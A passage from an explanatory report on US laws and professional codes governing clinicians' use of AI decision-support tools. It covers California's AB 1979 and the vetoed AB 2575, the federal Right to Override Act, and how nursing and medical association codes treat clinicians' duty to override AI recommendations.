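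Other states require more. The Academy describes a Utah law that requires members of licensed occupations to disclose their use of generative AI before communicating with a patient. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to disclose the use of AI in a health care service or treatment to the patient or the patient's personal representative. In the ventilator case, that representative would probably be the daughter. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that several other states have passed disclosure or consent laws, while a December 2025 federal executive order opposes "cumbersome regulation" of AI.

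These laws mainly require disclosure. A hospital could comply by telling the daughter that staff used AI, without telling her what it recommended or why. The patient council members whom Stein and colleagues interviewed wanted more than that.

The Academy would go further than any of these laws. It holds that patients, families and clinicians have a right to know when and how staff use AI, and that every tool used for individual care should explain its output clearly. It also acknowledges that many systems cannot show how they reached a conclusion. Hospitals that took its position literally would have to stop using those systems for individual care or accept explanations that may not reflect how the systems work.

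### California and the right to disagree

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, which protects clinicians' judgment, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians' jobs when they used that judgment. The California Nurses Association had sponsored both bills.

From January 2027, AB 1979 will require hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It will also forbid them from letting AI perform a licensed professional's clinical functions by itself. Holland & Knight describe the law as applying to AI systems whose recommendations aid clinical decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. That definition seems to cover advice to withdraw a ventilator today, but probably not advice on whether to tell a patient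 about a colleague's error.

The law applies to nurses as well as physicians, but only within their scope of practice. The bedside nurse keeps her independent judgment about her own assessments and actions, but the law does not give her a say in whether the physician orders the withdrawal. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, and licensing boards will enforce the law.

The bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they used a systematically biased model. The result also shows a limit of her law, because even if a hospital leaves clinicians free to disagree with a model, they may not notice when they should.

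AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against staff for overriding a decision support system or for relying on one. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), the bill would also have prevented developers and hospitals from escaping liability in lawsuits by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system was the real cause of the harm.

An earlier draft would have required more transparency. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) describes an April version that would have required hospitals to give staff and affected patients a description of each tool's inputs, how it generated output, and its known risks, along with a notice that staff may override it. Hospitals would have had to provide this information at least 90 days before first using a new tool. CalMatters' summary of the final bill doesn't mention these requirements.

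The nurses' association sponsored the bill, while the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, was among its opponents in April. National Nurses United argued that developers should not be able to scapegoat the worker who used their tool. Opponents replied in the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) that hospitals use AI only to assist staff and do not let it make decisions about care.

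Newsom gave two reasons for the veto, according to Holland & Knight. He thought it impractical to judge whether an employer had acted "solely" because of an override, and he doubted that the state's labour commissioner had the medical expertise to judge clinical care. The word "solely" had entered the bill by May (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The wording would have been a problem for nurses too, because a hospital that disciplined a nurse for an override that delayed care could have cited the delay as a separate reason.

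Nurses have other protections despite the veto. California already bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, so a nurse who reported that a program had never received a patient's remark would have some protection. From July 2027, another new law, SB 947, will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone. A manager would then need other evidence to discipline a nurse, such as a supervisor's review, but that review could still criticise the nurse for overriding the software.

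### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a US Senate bill, would give clinicians much stronger protection across the country. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in October 2025, and by August 2026 its LegiScan page (2025) still showed no progress beyond introduction. Markey has complained that some nurses cannot override decision software without permission, according to MeriTalk.

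The bill's definition would cover an ethics adviser more clearly than AB 1979's does. It applies to technology that uses clinical guidelines or patterns in training data to support decisions and that produces a recommendation, which need not concern diagnosis or treatment. The bill regulates employers that use such technology, so it might not apply when a nurse consults a chatbot privately.

An employer would have to let health professionals override the software promptly when they judged this was right for the patient. It would also have to train them to do so and teach them the tool's limitations. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would meet every quarter to review the policy. Employers could not dismiss, demote or discipline anyone for a proper override, or give them a bad review or a worse schedule because of it.

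The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Staff could also sue, and a court could award them $5,000 to $20,000 for each time the employer punished them for an override, plus damages for lost pay.

The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output", which applies more clearly to the physician than to the nurse. In the ventilator case, the physician could override the program by keeping the ventilator on. The nurse cannot make that decision, so a nurse who told the physician that the program lacked important information would not be overriding it.

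A separate section forbids retaliation against anyone who seeks help from the employer, the government or a union with a concern related to such software. If the nurse asked her manager to intervene because nobody had entered the patient's remark, the hospital could not punish her. But the hospital would not have to act on her concern, and the physician would not have to reply.

The bill would also bar employers from sharing records of how often a named clinician overrides the software, except when informing a patient about a decision or taking part in certain legal proceedings. This would make it harder for managers to pressure clinicians who override it often. Hospitals could still review the software's performance, for example by counting how often staff across all departments rejected its advice to go against a patient's refusal.

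The bill expressly does not protect clinicians from malpractice or negligence claims over care they provide by overriding the software. That is reasonable, because a clinician can override good advice for bad reasons. But clinicians would still feel pressure to follow AI for fear of being sued.

### What the professional codes demand

Professional codes reach ethical recommendations more easily than the laws do, because they apply to a clinician's conduct whatever kind of software she uses. They ask a good deal of the individual:

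| Organisation | What it asks of the individual | What it offers in return |
|---|---|---|
| American Nurses Association | Stay informed about technology, weigh its benefits and harms, and remain accountable when it fails | Support for raising concerns, for refusing on grounds of conscience, and for a nursing voice in hospitals' decisions |
| International Council of Nurses | Ensure that technology is compatible with people's safety, dignity and rights, and that AI does not replace human relationships | Conscientious objection to particular procedures, if the patient still gets timely care |
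| American Medical Association | Keep responsibility for clinical decisions, and tell patients when AI directly affects their care | Policy calling for explainable tools, and for liability to fall on those who impose AI in a way that prevents clinicians from reducing its risks |
| World Medical Association | Take responsibility for medical decisions, and do not change sound judgments on instructions that conflict with medical considerations | Support for professional independence, and conscientious objection under conditions that protect the patient |

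None of these organisations can make a hospital change its software. Their codes can influence licensing boards and courts, and a clinician can cite one to a manager. But while a clinician may be held accountable for breaking a code, the organisation that wrote it cannot hold a hospital accountable for preventing her from following it.

Requiring a nurse to remain accountable when technology fails makes sense if she can check the technology or refuse to use it. The requirement is harder to defend if she cannot see what the program received, cannot correct it, and learns of its advice only through a physician's order.

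The International Council of Nurses asks nurses to ensure that technology is compatible with patients' rights, but bedside nurses rarely choose what their hospitals buy. The American Nurses Association at least adds a collective remedy in its code, which the Academy quotes as saying that nurses should make sure that "the voice of nursing is present when decisions are made in healthcare systems". Before the hospital signs the contract, a nurse on the purchasing committee could ask for a field for patients' later remarks, which would do more than objecting after the program has made its recommendation.

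Under the World Medical Association's code, a physician who disagrees with a program on medical grounds can treat a hospital's instruction to follow it as one she must resist. The code gives less guidance in the ventilator case, where the physician agrees with the program and the dispute is not mainly about medical facts.

The American Medical Association addresses hidden reasoning most directly. A policy it adopted in 2025 says that clinical AI tools should explain how they reach their output in terms a qualified person can understand, and that an independent body should check those explanations. The association probably had diagnosis and treatment in mind. An independent body could test whether an AI ethics adviser's explanation reflected what drove its recommendation, but it would still have to decide whose judgment to use in assessing whether the reasons were good.
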